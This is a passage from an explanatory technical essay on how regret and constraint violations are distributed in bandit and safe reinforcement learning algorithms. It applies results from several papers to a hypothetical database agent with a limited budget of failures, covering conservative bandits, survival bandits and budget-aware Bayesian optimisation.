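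The tail is somewhat lighter if each task either succeeds or fails, because a trial can't go worse than failing. For commands that work 60% and 55% of the time, the probability falls as x to the power −1.15. The exponent approaches −1 as the success rates get closer. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much broader classes of rewards. For a version of KL-UCB, they prove that the tail is no heavier than 1/x, and they find the exact exponent when rewards take a known, finite set of values. They leave the exact exponent open for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

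### When the model is slightly wrong

These results assume that the algorithm's model of the rewards is correct. If the true variance is twice what KL-UCB assumes, Fan and Glynn show that the tail falls only as 1/√x. Average regret then grows at least about as fast as √T instead of log T. Overstating the variance makes the tail fall faster, so a company that is unsure how noisy its tasks are should guess high.

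Dependence between tasks can be as harmful. Suppose the better command succeeds 80% of the time and the other 70%. If results are independent, the exponent is −1.34. But failures often cluster, for example when a server is overloaded. If the better command succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.58.

Even with a correct model, the usual measures of spread are misleading. In the archiving example, typical regret is about 276 minutes, give or take 105. But the true standard deviation grows almost as fast as √T, because rare runs lose a large share of the maximum. A supplier that estimates the spread from a few dozen test runs will probably see none of these rare runs.

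### The effect on the budget

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of exceeding the reference policy's failures by more than 1,000. The budget needed for a smaller chance depends on the tail:

| Tail | Budget for 1% | Budget for 0.1% | Budget for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√x | 1,000 | 100,000 | All 1,000,000 tasks |
| 1/x | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1/x² | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| Exponential, falling by a factor of e every 200 failures | 1,000 | 1,460 | 1,920 |

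Each tenfold cut in the probability of ruin requires ten times the budget if the tail falls as 1/x, as with the insurer's Pareto losses, but a budget only 460 failures larger if the tail is exponential.

Limiting the damage from any single failure solved the insurer's problem but doesn't help here, because each failure may be tiny and the total large only because there are so many. Stopping the agent when the budget runs out does help, but the company then has to do without it until someone finds out what went wrong.

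### Buying a lighter tail

The simplest remedy is more exploration. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB to try apparently inferior actions 1 + b times as often, which steepens the tail to an exponent of −(1 + b) or below. Average regret also rises by a factor of 1 + b, and they prove that no algorithm can get that exponent on every problem with a smaller increase in average regret. With b = 1, the archiving agent loses about 553 minutes on average instead of 276, and its tail falls as 1/x² instead of 1/x. Its average regret also stays of order log T if the true variance is up to twice what it assumes. These benefits seem well worth losing another four and a half hours a year.

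An exponential tail requires a larger increase in average regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, prove that an algorithm can't have an exponential tail if its average regret on every fixed problem grows more slowly than any power of T. They therefore give up log T regret and aim for worst-case average regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

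Their design changes the allowance for uncertainty that the algorithm adds to each action's estimated reward. The standard allowance after n trials is proportional to √(log T / n). They use c/n, where c is proportional to √(T log T). The new allowance is much larger at the start, when an unlucky run does the most harm, but it shrinks faster.

We can see why this works by treating the comparison between two actions as a surplus process. In one version of the algorithm, the agent tries both actions in turn and drops one when its total reward falls more than 2c behind the other's. Think of the better action as having an account that starts at 2c and gains the gap between the two actions, Δ, on average per round. The agent wrongly drops the better action only if this account is ruined. If rewards follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, Lundberg's bound gives

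P(the agent drops the better action) ≤ exp(−2cΔ)

If that happens, the agent loses at most ΔT. So the chance of losing more than x in this way is at most exp(−2cx/T), which is an exponential tail. Otherwise, the agent drops the worse action after about 2c/Δ rounds, having lost about 2c whatever the gap.

For the archiving agent, c = 500 means spending about 1,000 minutes on exploration. The chance of losing more than x minutes by dropping the faster method is then at most exp(−x/1,000), so making that chance ten times smaller adds only 2,300 minutes to the budget. A larger c makes large losses less likely but lengthens exploration. Exploration takes 2c minutes and the typical loss from a serious mistake is T/(2c) minutes. These are equal when 2c = √T, which is where the √T in the theorem comes from.

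With c of this order, Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that the chance of losing a constant fraction of T falls at least as fast as exp(−k√T) for some constant k > 0. No algorithm whose worst-case average regret is of order √T can make it fall faster, except by a larger k. This guarantee adds the most regret on easy problems, because the agent keeps trying even an obviously worse action until it has lost about 2c.

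They also simulated 5,000 runs of 500 choices between actions worth 0.2 and 0.8 on average. With very little exploration, a standard optimistic algorithm earned an average of 350 per run and the new design 393, out of a possible 400. Some of the standard algorithm's runs earned only about 100, the amount an agent would earn by always picking the worse action. With an exploration allowance eight times as large, the standard algorithm averaged 390. In a test with four actions, the same increase lowered the new design's average from 371 to 310. A company that chooses the design with the better theorem therefore still needs to tune its settings.

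*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out the compromises between these two extremes. If the company accepts average regret of order T^β on each fixed problem, where T is the number of tasks, the chance that regret exceeds a much larger amount x can fall as fast as exp(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithms. This requires the algorithm to know T in advance; otherwise the best possible rate is exp(−x^β). With β = 1/4 and a million tasks, the chance of losing more than 10,000 is of order exp(−32) if the algorithm knows T and exp(−10) if it doesn't. The company should therefore decide, before the agent starts, how many tasks it will do.

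A lighter tail is worth extra exploration if failures can be repaired, but that exploration can make irreversible failures more likely. If it raises the average number of violations, E[V_T], then the bound on the probability of catastrophe, q × E[V_T], also rises.

For a given average number of violations, a heavy tail lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one violation in 1,000 is irreversible, independently of the others. An agent that always commits ten violations has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that commits 10,000 violations with probability 0.1%, and otherwise none, has the same average but only about a 0.1% chance, because all its violations happen in the same rare case. The company should therefore run extra trials to lighten the tail only to protect its repair budget, and only where those trials can't destroy anything permanently.

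### Beyond bandits

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the immediate reward, but most agents' actions also change the situation they face next. In *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) give what they believe is the first analysis of how regret is distributed in that setting, for learners that work in episodes of H steps.

Two optimistic algorithms make larger allowances for uncertainty than usual. Once x passes a baseline, the upper limit on the probability that their regret exceeds x falls like the tail of a bell curve, roughly as exp(−x²/(H³K)) for K episodes of H steps. Beyond a second threshold, the limit falls more slowly or levels off, depending on whether the allowance uses K. Raising a setting α, which lies between 0 and 1, makes very large regret less likely, but the limit on average regret then grows faster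 with K, as K^α.

The constants make the theorem useless for the database agent's first year. Suppose we treat its million tasks as 200,000 episodes of five tasks, with only ten possible states, two actions and a gap of at least 0.1 between the best action and the other. For the first of the two algorithms, the baseline is over 11 million whatever α is, while the agent can lose at most 1 million. The agent would have to work for at least 11 years before the theorem ruled out any possible loss. The algorithm may do far better than its guarantee, but the company would have to test it to find out.

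The theorem also requires every episode to begin in the same state, which rules out permanent damage.

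## Reading guarantees on constraint violations

A supplier may offer a bound on constraint violations rather than on regret. Such a bound is usually closer to what the company needs, but researchers total violations in several ways, and an agent with "zero constraint violation" may still commit 1,000 actual violations a year.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most of these theorems concern a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step, the agent chooses an action in its current state, which earns a reward, incurs a cost and determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost of each episode within a limit b.

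For the database agent, suppose each violation counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0. We again treat the year's million tasks as 200,000 episodes of five tasks each. A limit of b = 0.005 then allows one violation per 200 episodes on average, or 1,000 a year.

The agent doesn't know the costs in advance, so some of its policies may exceed the limit while it learns. Let v_k be the expected cost of the policy it uses in episode k. Researchers add up the excess over K episodes in different ways:

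- **Signed violation** is the sum of v_k − b, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it.
- **Hard violation** is the sum of v_k − b over only those episodes where it is positive.
- **Per-step violation** depends on the states the agent actually visits. It adds up the amount by which each state's cost exceeds a threshold.

Suppose v_k is 0.009 in the first half of the year and 0.001 in the second. The signed violation at the end of the year is zero, but the hard violation is 100,000 × 0.004 = 400.

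If nothing replenishes the failure budget, the signed violation is enough. The expected number of violations is Kb plus the signed violation, here 1,000, and the count can't have been higher earlier in the year.

But suppose the company pays for repairs as it goes, from a reserve that starts with enough for 200 violations, and adds enough for 0.005 violations per episode. In the first half of the year, the reserve shrinks by the cost of 0.004 violations per episode, so it runs out after 50,000 episodes, at the end of March. The signed violation for the year doesn't show this.

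A reserve equal to the hard violation, 400, would have been enough. At any point, the account has fallen by the signed violation so far, which can't exceed the hard violation for the whole year. The same reserve works if the company can't save unused income, as with repair hours, because the backlog then equals the signed violation over some recent stretch. The reserve covers only expected costs, so the company needs somewhat more in case actual costs are higher.

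### Bounds that grow as √K

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) proves that, with probability 1 − δ, regret and hard violation over K episodes are both at most of order √K, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes. For 200,000 episodes, √K is about 450. The best earlier bound in a similar setting was of order K^(3/4), which is about 9,500 for the same K, and it allowed good episodes to cancel bad ones.

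"Linear" means that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. The theorem also assumes that after each episode the agent learns the cost of every action, including those it didn't take. Nobody can tell the database agent what a deletion it never ran would have destroyed. Yu and colleagues note that they can adapt the method to use only observed costs if those costs come from a fixed distribution.

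The full bound contains other factors, including a term of order d³H⁴ for episodes of H steps. If episodes last five steps and the agent has ten states and two actions, with a separate feature for each state-action pair, then d = 20 and this term is 5 million. The agent can commit at most a million violations a year. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound drops below the worst case after about eight years.

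Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, prove bounds of order √t that hold at every episode t simultaneously. The bounds cover hard violation if the costs come from a fixed distribution, but only signed violation if the costs change arbitrarily.

The agent violates constraints because its algorithm is optimistic about costs and treats an untried action as safe until the results show otherwise.

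Unusually, the theorem gives all its constants, so we can calculate the bound for the database agent. The theorem requires us to count each of the ten states separately at each of the five steps, which gives 50 states. If we allow the guarantee a 0.5% chance of failing, the bound on hard violation after a year is about 20 million, which is 20 times the largest possible value. The bound would take about 500 years to fall below the largest possible value and become informative. The algorithm did much better in simulations, but if the company expects similar results, it is relying on the simulations and not on the theorem.

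Neither of these results requires Slater's condition, a common assumption that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Bounds that use the condition often get worse as the margin between that policy and the limit shrinks. If the limit is 0.005 and the lowest value any policy can achieve is 0.004, the margin is 0.001, and a bound proportional to one over the margin contains a factor of 1,000.

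The condition can't hold if the company wants a limit of zero, since costs can't be negative and no policy can have a cost below zero. If a guarantee doesn't require the condition, the company can set b = 0 for irreversible failures, as long as some policy never causes any. Hard violation is then the expected number of irreversible failures. A bound of order √K on that number is little use if even one such failure is unacceptable.

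### Accepting less reward for fewer violations

An agent can reduce its violations by aiming for a stricter limit than the real one. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) start with a wide safety margin and shrink it as the agent learns. In each episode, the policy exceeds the real limit only if the learning error is larger than the margin. They choose a margin that shrinks no faster than the error, so that hard violation (which they call strong violation) stays nearly constant however long the agent runs.

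The margin has to shrink slowly, in proportion to k^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. The agent gives up reward while the margin is in place, and regret grows as K^(5/6). Over 200,000 episodes, that is about 26,000 before constants, compared with about 450 if regret grew as √K. This might be a good tradeoff for a company that cares much more about avoiding violations than about speed.

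However, the "constant" includes a start-up period in which the proof assumes that every episode is as bad as possible. The length of this period grows at least as fast as H⁹. For episodes of five tasks, that is about two million episodes, or ten years of work, even if every other factor is 1. The algorithm kept violations near zero in small simulations. But Zuo and colleagues had shrunk the margin by a factor of 100,000 because the theoretical one was too cautious, so the tests support a less cautious algorithm than the one in the theorem.

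The theorem also requires Slater's condition, which is that at least one policy is strictly within the limit, though the agent needn't know which. An agent that does know one can avoid exceeding the limit at all. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) give the agent such a policy and its cost. Before each episode, the algorithm calculates the highest plausible cost of a new policy. It then chooses at random between the new policy and the safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit.

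Suppose the safe policy costs 0.001 per episode. In the first episode, the agent has no data on the new policy, which picks actions at random, so it assumes the maximum cost of 5. It uses this policy with probability 0.08% and the safe one otherwise. The expected cost is at most 0.0008 × 5 + 0.9992 × 0.001, or about 0.005. Under the theorem, this counts as zero violation, even though the agent has a 0.08% chance of taking five random actions on a live database.

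If nobody knows a safe policy, the agent first has to find one. Li and colleagues prove that total violation is then at most the length of this start-up phase times the largest cost per episode, and that every later policy is within the limit. The length doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards, but it can still make the bound far too large to use, because it grows as one over the square of Slater's margin. If the limit is 0.005, the margin can't exceed 0.005. With ten states and two actions, the theoretical length is then about five billion episodes, or 25,000 years, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

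### Counting the states an agent visits

A limit on expected cost lets an agent enter dangerous states occasionally. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) instead looks for a policy that never enters them.

Their algorithm records which states have followed each action and works backwards from the dangerous ones. Suppose every available command might crash the database when a disk is 98% full. That state is then dangerous too, even though nothing has gone wrong yet, so the agent should avoid any action that might lead to it.

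The per-step violation over T tasks is of order √(ST) + S²AH², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The second term arises because the agent learns that an action can lead to a particular state only when it first does so. With ten states, two actions and five steps, this can happen up to 1,000 times, and each time can cause violations at all five steps of an episode. The second term therefore contributes up to 5,000 violations, on top of about 3,200 from the first.

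If every dangerous state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, the first term becomes a constant divided by the gap. The company can also convert the total violation into a limit on the number of visits to dangerous states. With a gap of 0.5, each visit adds at least 0.5, so a total violation of 5,000 means at most 10,000 visits. The company can use that number directly in the conversions from violations to ruin. Without a gap, the same total could come from any number of tiny violations.

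Xiong and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with fairly low regret on every problem must have violations of order √(ST) on some problem. An agent that starts with no knowledge of safe actions can't guarantee zero violations, for much the same reason that no learner can solve "Heaven or Hell". Their method is therefore suitable for disks that fill up and recover, but not for commands that might destroy the only copy of a table.

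### Conservative bandits

All the results so far limit how far an agent exceeds some threshold. A conservative bandit algorithm instead keeps a running account and stops taking risks before the account runs out. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can't afford to be more than 10% behind its usual revenue at any time. Its account after t rounds is

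Z_t = reward so far − (1 − α) × reward the default action would have earned

where α is the share the company can afford to lose. The algorithm has to keep Z_t at zero or above at all times.

Suppose the database agent's default way of archiving tables works 90% of the time, and α is 10%. Each default task adds an average of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 to the account. A task done with a new method that never works subtracts 0.81, so it takes nine default tasks to offset one such trial. If α is 1%, it takes 99.

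Before trying a new method, the algorithm calculates the lowest plausible balance after the trial. If that balance is below zero, the algorithm uses the default instead. With probability 1 − δ, the account then never falls below zero, however long the agent runs.

A simpler approach is to use the default until the account could cover all the losses that learning might cause, but with these numbers that multiplies the worst-case regret by about 11. With four new methods and a million tasks, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 2,000 for an ordinary algorithm, 22,000 for the simple approach and 2,044 for the better one. Wu and colleagues prove that extra regret of roughly this kind is unavoidable.

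This account resembles an insurer's surplus, with the default action supplying the income. Unlike an insurer, whose claims arrive whether or not it can pay them, the agent chooses when to take a risk. It can always rebuild the account as long as the default is reliable. Z_t starts at zero, so the agent must first build up the account, but a company with a reserve could start Z_t at B and let the agent experiment immediately.

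The account uses each method's average reward and leaves out luck. Over 10,000 tasks with a 90% success rate, the number of successes typically differs from 9,000 by about 30, so the real balance can be negative while the theoretical one is positive. A second version tracks actual rewards. It tries something new only if a reward of zero would not make the balance negative, so the real balance never falls below zero if the default earns a fixed, known amount. This version may learn very slowly. The theorem guarantees that the first year is safe, but its bound on regret in the example is about 40 million, which is too large to guarantee that the year is useful.

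Both versions assume that no task earns less than zero. If one bad trial could lose the whole database, the company would have to enter that loss in the account, and the agent would then never be allowed to run the trial. That is the right outcome, but it depends on someone recognising the danger in advance.

### What zero violation permits

The expected number of real violations is Kb plus the signed violation, and for most theorems Kb is soon much the larger term. After 25 years, Kb is 25,000 for the database agent, while √K is about 2,200. The company should therefore consider b at least as carefully as the rate in the theorem.

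If a constraint allows 1,000 failures a year, an agent that fails exactly 1,000 times every year has zero constraint violation. If one failure in 100,000 is irreversible, the risk of an irreversible failure is about 1% in the first year and 63% over a century.

The limit may also hold only on average across kinds of task. Pandit and colleagues point out that a policy can exceed it in some contexts if it stays below it in others. Suppose a tenth of the episodes involve billing tables. The agent could average 0.041 violations in those and 0.001 in the rest, and still meet the limit of 0.005. Concentrating violations there would be bad if billing data is the hardest to restore. Pandit and colleagues prove that the same rates are possible when the limit applies in every context, so a company can reasonably ask for a limit of that kind.

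A better idea might be to count only irreversible violations as costs. The company could set b to 0.005/200,000, or one in 40 million per episode. Zero constraint violation would then keep the chance of ruin to 0.5% a year, plus the chance δ that the guarantee fails. But an agent at that limit would cause one catastrophe every 200 years on average, so it couldn't learn from its own trials whether a policy was safe enough. Someone would have to supply a safe policy and good evidence about its risk.

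The CMDP theorems above also assume a reset after every episode, so even losing the only copy of a table counts as at most five violations. The company can use such a theorem to plan for repairable failures, but for irreversible ones it can use the bound only up to the first catastrophe. The table below uses the bound this way, with "excess" meaning expected violations beyond the permitted Kb.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What it yields for ruin |
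|---|---|---|
| Signed violation of order √K at the end of the year | Depends on the theorem | Limits the year's expected violations, but an account with income can run out earlier |
| Hard violation of order √K (Yu and colleagues) | Linear structure; the agent sees the costs of actions it didn't take | A reserve for the excess; irreversible risk keeps accumulating |
| Hard violation of order √t at every episode t (Stradi and colleagues) | Costs from a fixed distribution | The same, with a limit that also holds during the year |
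| Near-constant hard violation (Zuo and colleagues) | Slater's condition | Almost no further excess after a long start-up; risk from Kb remains |
| Zero violation (Li and colleagues) | A known safe policy with known costs | No excess; risk from Kb remains |
| Zero violation after a start-up phase (Li and colleagues) | Slater's condition | No useful limit on irreversible risk during start-up; then risk from Kb remains |
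| Constant per-step violation (Xiong and colleagues) | A clear gap between safe and dangerous states; some policy avoids all danger | A limit on visits to dangerous states, any of which may be irreversible |
| Z_t never below zero (Wu and colleagues) | A reliable default action; bounded losses | The account of average rewards never runs out; irreversible losses need separate protection |

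## Spending a limited number of failures while learning

A conservative bandit can experiment because it has a reliable default action that it can use to recover its losses. An agent without such a default must learn which actions are good while each failed trial brings it closer to having to stop, so it needs a rule for deciding which trials are worth risking a failure.

### The survival bandit

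Perotto et al. (2019), in *Open Problem*, described this situation as a survival bandit. The agent starts with a budget B, adds each gain, subtracts each loss, and stops for good when the budget runs out. Perotto et al. asked how to define regret for such an agent, whether methods for similar bandit problems still work, and what strategy is best. Riou et al. answered much of this for gains and losses of one unit.

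Suppose the company sets aside a fund of 20 hours of contractor time so that the database agent can try two new ways of rebuilding indexes, one in parallel and one in stages. Each use either saves an hour, which the company adds to the fund, or loses an hour, which comes out of it. One method saves an hour with probability 0.6 and loses an hour with probability 0.4. The other is equally likely to save or lose an hour, and the agent isn't told which method is which.

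If the agent always uses a method that wins with probability w and loses with probability l, its chance of eventual ruin is (l/w)^B when w is larger than l, and 1 otherwise. This is Lundberg's bound with R = log(w/l), and it is exact here because an account that moves one unit at a time cannot overshoot zero. Someone who knows the better method has a ruin probability of (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%.

As in "Heaven or Hell", the agent has to make its first choice without data, so no learner can match that figure in both possible cases. Each use of the worse method, whether parallel or staged, raises the chance of eventual ruin by a twelfth.

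Riou and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards. Every policy earns less than some other policy on at least one problem, by an amount proportional to T, because a ruined agent earns nothing for the rest of the period. They therefore look for a policy that no other can beat on one problem without doing worse on another.

### Giving each action its own share

They also prove a lower limit on the probability of ruin. To calculate it, the budget is divided among the actions in any proportions. Each action has some probability of eventually using up its share if the agent takes no other action, and the limit is the product of these probabilities. A policy with a lower ruin probability than this product on one problem must have a higher one on some other problem.

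The proof uses a change of measure, as Fan and Glynn's did. In a hypothetical world where every action loses on average, any policy is eventually ruined, and we can record the share of the budget it lost on each action. The same losses can happen by bad luck in the real world, with a probability that is roughly a product of one factor per action. Every policy therefore divides the budget into shares like these, even if it wasn't designed to.

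Riou and colleagues reach the limit with a simple rule called EXPLOIT. Each action gets its own share of B, which rises with that action's gains and falls with its losses. The agent may use any action whose share is above zero, and it is ruined only if every share runs out. Whether a share runs out depends only on that action's results, so the order in which the agent tries the actions does not affect the chance of eventual ruin, which is the product of the chances that each share runs out.

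In the example, the even method eventually uses up any share. If each method gets 10 hours, the ruin probability is (2/3)¹⁰ × 1, or about 1.7%. Other splits do better in one case and worse in the other:

| Split of the 20 hours | Ruin if the parallel method is better | Ruin if the staged method is better |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 for parallel | 0.03% | 100% |
| 15 for parallel, 5 for staged | 0.23% | 13% |
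| 10 for each | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Not knowing which method is better makes the agent 58 times as likely to be ruined, raising the probability from 0.03% to 1.7%. The company could offset this added risk with a larger fund. To keep the ruin probability below 0.5%, it needs a fund of 14 hours if the better method is known and 28 hours if it isn't.

With ten methods, of which nine are even, the agent needs 140 hours. If it keeps the fund at 20 hours, each method gets only two, and the ruin probability is 44%. Removing unpromising methods before the agent starts is therefore very valuable. But how much splitting the fund adds to the risk of ruin depends on how bad the alternatives are. If there are two methods and both win 60% of the time, splitting the fund adds no risk, since (2/3)¹⁰ × (2/3)¹⁰ equals (2/3)²⁰.

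Prior knowledge helps, but the company shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the parallel method is the better one. If it gives that method the whole fund, the ruin probability is about 10%, nearly all of it from the case where the company is wrong. The best split is 13 hours for the parallel method and seven for the staged one, which lowers the ruin probability to about 1%.

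Learning on a test copy of the database would be better still, because failures there don't use up the fund. About 270 trials of each method would identify the better one with 99% probability. The company could then split the fund 16 to 4, which would give a ruin probability of about 0.35%. This assumes the methods work as well on the live database as on the copy.

### Exploring more as the account grows

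EXPLOIT never returns to an action whose share has run out. If the weaker method is also favourable and wins 55% of the time, the ruin probability is only 0.23%, but the better method still has a 1.7% chance of using up its share if the agent keeps trying both. If that happens, the agent forgoes an average of 0.1 hours per use for as long as it runs.

Riou and colleagues fix this with a variant that explores more as the account grows. In the simplest version, the agent follows EXPLOIT until the account exceeds B², or 400 hours. It then treats 400 as a new starting budget, gives each method a share of 200, and reconsiders any method it had dropped. It repeats this at 800 hours, 1,200 hours and so on. In the original example, these restarts add less than 10⁻³⁵ to the ruin probability, because a good method almost never uses up a share of 200.

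With suitable restart points, a surviving agent's average reward approaches that of the best action. For their full optimality theorem, Riou and colleagues multiply the restart points by log T, where T is the number of tasks, so the agent has to know T in advance. For a million tasks, the first restart would come at about 5,600 hours instead of 400.

In one test, the algorithms chose among three actions, with a starting budget of 9 and up to 20,000 rounds. The first action won 50% of the time and lost 40%, which gave it the highest average. The second won 10% and lost 5%, which made it the safest. The third lost on average. Thompson sampling ran out of budget in 30% of 200 runs, and a standard optimistic algorithm did in 10%. Four versions of EXPLOIT ran out in 4.5% to 8% of runs.

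The product formula gives a ruin probability of 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%, for plain EXPLOIT with equal shares, so the differences among the four versions may well be due to chance. An agent that knew the action with the highest reward and always used it would have a ruin probability of 13%, about twice that of a learner following EXPLOIT.

Spreading a small budget over many actions is dangerous whatever the algorithm. In *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021), learners with a budget of 10 chose among ten actions whose chances of winning ranged from 45% to 55%. Always choosing the best action led to survival in 86% of runs of 5,000 rounds, but no learner survived in more than 37%. The optimistic algorithm UCB1 survived in only 25%, because it explored heavily at the start, when losses were most likely to ruin it.

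The theory is less exact if losses vary in size. For gains and losses of up to one unit, Riou and colleagues estimate that the imprecision in their result is equivalent to at most K + 1 extra units of budget, where K is the number of actions. With two methods, that is three extra hours.

### Budgets that only go down

In a survival bandit, gains refill the budget. A budget of allowed violations usually doesn't refill, since a successful task doesn't undo an earlier violation. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study budgets of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. Each step causes either no damage or one unit of damage, and the total in an episode must stay within a limit M with probability 1.

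Such an agent has to keep count of its violations. Suppose the database agent can archive a table by a quick method, which saves an hour but always causes one violation, or it can finish the job safely. If M is 5, the best plan is to use the quick method five times and then finish safely. But the database looks the same after the fifth violation as after the first, so a policy that depends only on the state of the database has to choose the quick method with the same probability each time. If that probability is above zero, a sixth violation is possible, so to stay within the limit the policy can never use the quick method.

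The solution is to include the remaining failure budget in the state, so that "five failures left" and "none left" are different situations. Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent then needs no other record of its history.

They use a version of this example to compare the hard limit with a limit on average damage. The best policy under the hard limit causes exactly five violations in every episode. If the limit is instead an average of five, the best policy that ignores the history chooses the quick method with probability 5/6 each time. That policy causes more than five violations in a third of episodes and more than 20 in about 2%.

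The agent also needs to know whether it can afford an action. Let k(s, a) be the smallest remaining budget with which it can safely take action a in state s. Then

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

where d is 1 if damage is possible on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The maximum allows for the worst result, and the minimum assumes that the agent then chooses the action that needs the smallest budget. To calculate k, start with zero everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly until nothing changes.

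Suppose a disk is full. Moving old logs to another disk may cause one violation. Deleting them may cause one violation and also break an index, and repairing the index may cause a second violation.

1. After the first pass, moving, deleting and repairing each need a budget of 1.
2. After the second pass, deleting needs 2, because the agent may have to repair the index afterwards.
3. The third pass changes nothing.

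With one failure left, the agent is allowed to move the logs but not delete them. If the agent simply stopped after its last permitted violation, it could leave the index broken. This method prevents that by reserving enough failures for the agent to finish what it starts.

The method ignores how likely the damage is. If each of a million tasks could cause a violation, and the agent has to do all of them, the budget must be at least a million, even if the expected number of violations is ten. If a repair can fail any number of times, and each failure causes damage, the required budget is infinite. The method is therefore practical only if the agent can always retreat to something harmless, such as read-only mode.

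The agent can learn k without estimating probabilities accurately, because k depends only on which results are possible. If every possible result has a probability of at least 1%, an agent with ten states and two actions needs about 1,130 samples of each action in each state to have a 99.5% chance of seeing every possible result. If the rarest result has a probability of one in a million, the agent needs about 11 million. The theorem also assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state without using up its budget, which is realistic on a test copy but not on a live database.

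A companion paper, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), treats some damage as unavoidable when an agent learns on the live system. Under its simplest rule, the agent drops an action the first time that action causes damage. An agent with 12 actions could then cause damage at most 12 times, however long it ran. But it would also drop any useful action that caused damage even once.

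A more tolerant rule drops a command only after strong evidence that its failure rate exceeds a set level. Suppose the company wants to drop commands that fail more than 1% of the time and keep those that fail less than 0.5%. If it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly dropping a good command, the agent will use a bad one up to about 1,540 times on average before dropping it. At a failure rate just above 1%, that means about 15 failures for each bad command.

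### Adjusting the risk to the failures left

A company may want to use its allowed failures to find the best settings for one job, such as the memory limit and batch size for rebuilding indexes. Bayesian optimisation is a common way to do this with few trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the result of each untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is, and uses both to choose the next trial.

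*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that adjusts the risk of each trial to the number of failures left. If the algorithm's required probability of safety, ρ, is above 50% and it has already found a safe area, it considers only settings that its model gives at least a probability ρ of being safe. Otherwise it searches everywhere, favoring settings that look safe.

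After each trial, the algorithm updates ρ through its normal score z, which is 0 when ρ is 50% and 2.33 when ρ is 99%:

new z = z + (2.33 − z)F/b − (2.33 + z)b/(2n)

Here F is 1 if the trial failed and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures left, and n is the number of trials left. Suppose ρ is 50% and 50 trials are left. If the latest trial failed, ρ rises to 64% with five failures left, or to 99% with only one left. If the trial succeeded and five failures are left, ρ falls to 45%, because the agent can take a little more risk.

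The algorithm starts with ρ at only 10%, so it takes most of its risks early. This makes sense when the budget doesn't refill, because information from an early failure can improve all the later trials. In a survival bandit, by contrast, the agent should be careful early and take more risks once its gains have built up the budget. So the company has to know whether success refills the budget before it chooses a method.

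Marco and colleagues tested their algorithm against two others on artificial problems, allowing 100 trials and ten failures. On problems with six settings to tune, their algorithm averaged 90 safe trials, while the others averaged 68 and 61. Its best safe result fell short of the true optimum by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.33 and 0.14 for the others. The runs varied so much that the difference between 0.09 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance.

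With ten settings, it completed more safe trials (28, compared with 15 and 16) and had a smaller shortfall (0.70, compared with 0.75 and 0.74). Knowing the remaining budget helps, but the search is still hard.

The algorithm also did best on two more realistic tasks. One was compressing a neural network to under 15 kilobytes, with 20 trials and five failures allowed. The other was tuning a simulated controller that balances a pole on a cart, with 100 trials and 15 failures allowed. The first test was repeated only five times and the second only ten.

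The failure budget here guides how much risk the algorithm takes, but does not guarantee that failures stay within the budget. When no failures are left, the algorithm still accepts settings with a 1% chance of failing. Over 50 more trials at that risk, the chance of at least one further failure is 39%. The 1% figure is itself only as accurate as the statistical model used to calculate it. The company still needs separate software that ends the trials when the budget runs out.

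### Distinguish or homogenize

Sometimes an agent has already failed and must recover before a resource runs out. Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, give the example of a rescue robot underground with 14% of its battery left. Its sensors suggest either a methane leak or smoke from a fire. It can use 6% of its battery to test which it is, or 6% to open the ventilation doors, but it can't do both and still get out. Once the doors are open, the same exit route works in either case, so the robot no longer needs to know the cause.

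They call the first option distinguishing and the second homogenizing. The Last Identifiable Margin is the smallest starting resource with which some strategy can keep the chance of failure within a limit δ, whichever fault is the true one. Below it, the agent can't guarantee recovery by either route.

If the results of actions are predictable enough, the agent can calculate this margin exactly. At each point, it compares two figures and takes the smaller:

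- the cost of the cheapest recovery plan that works for every fault still possible
- the cost of the best next action, plus the resource needed after the worst result of that action

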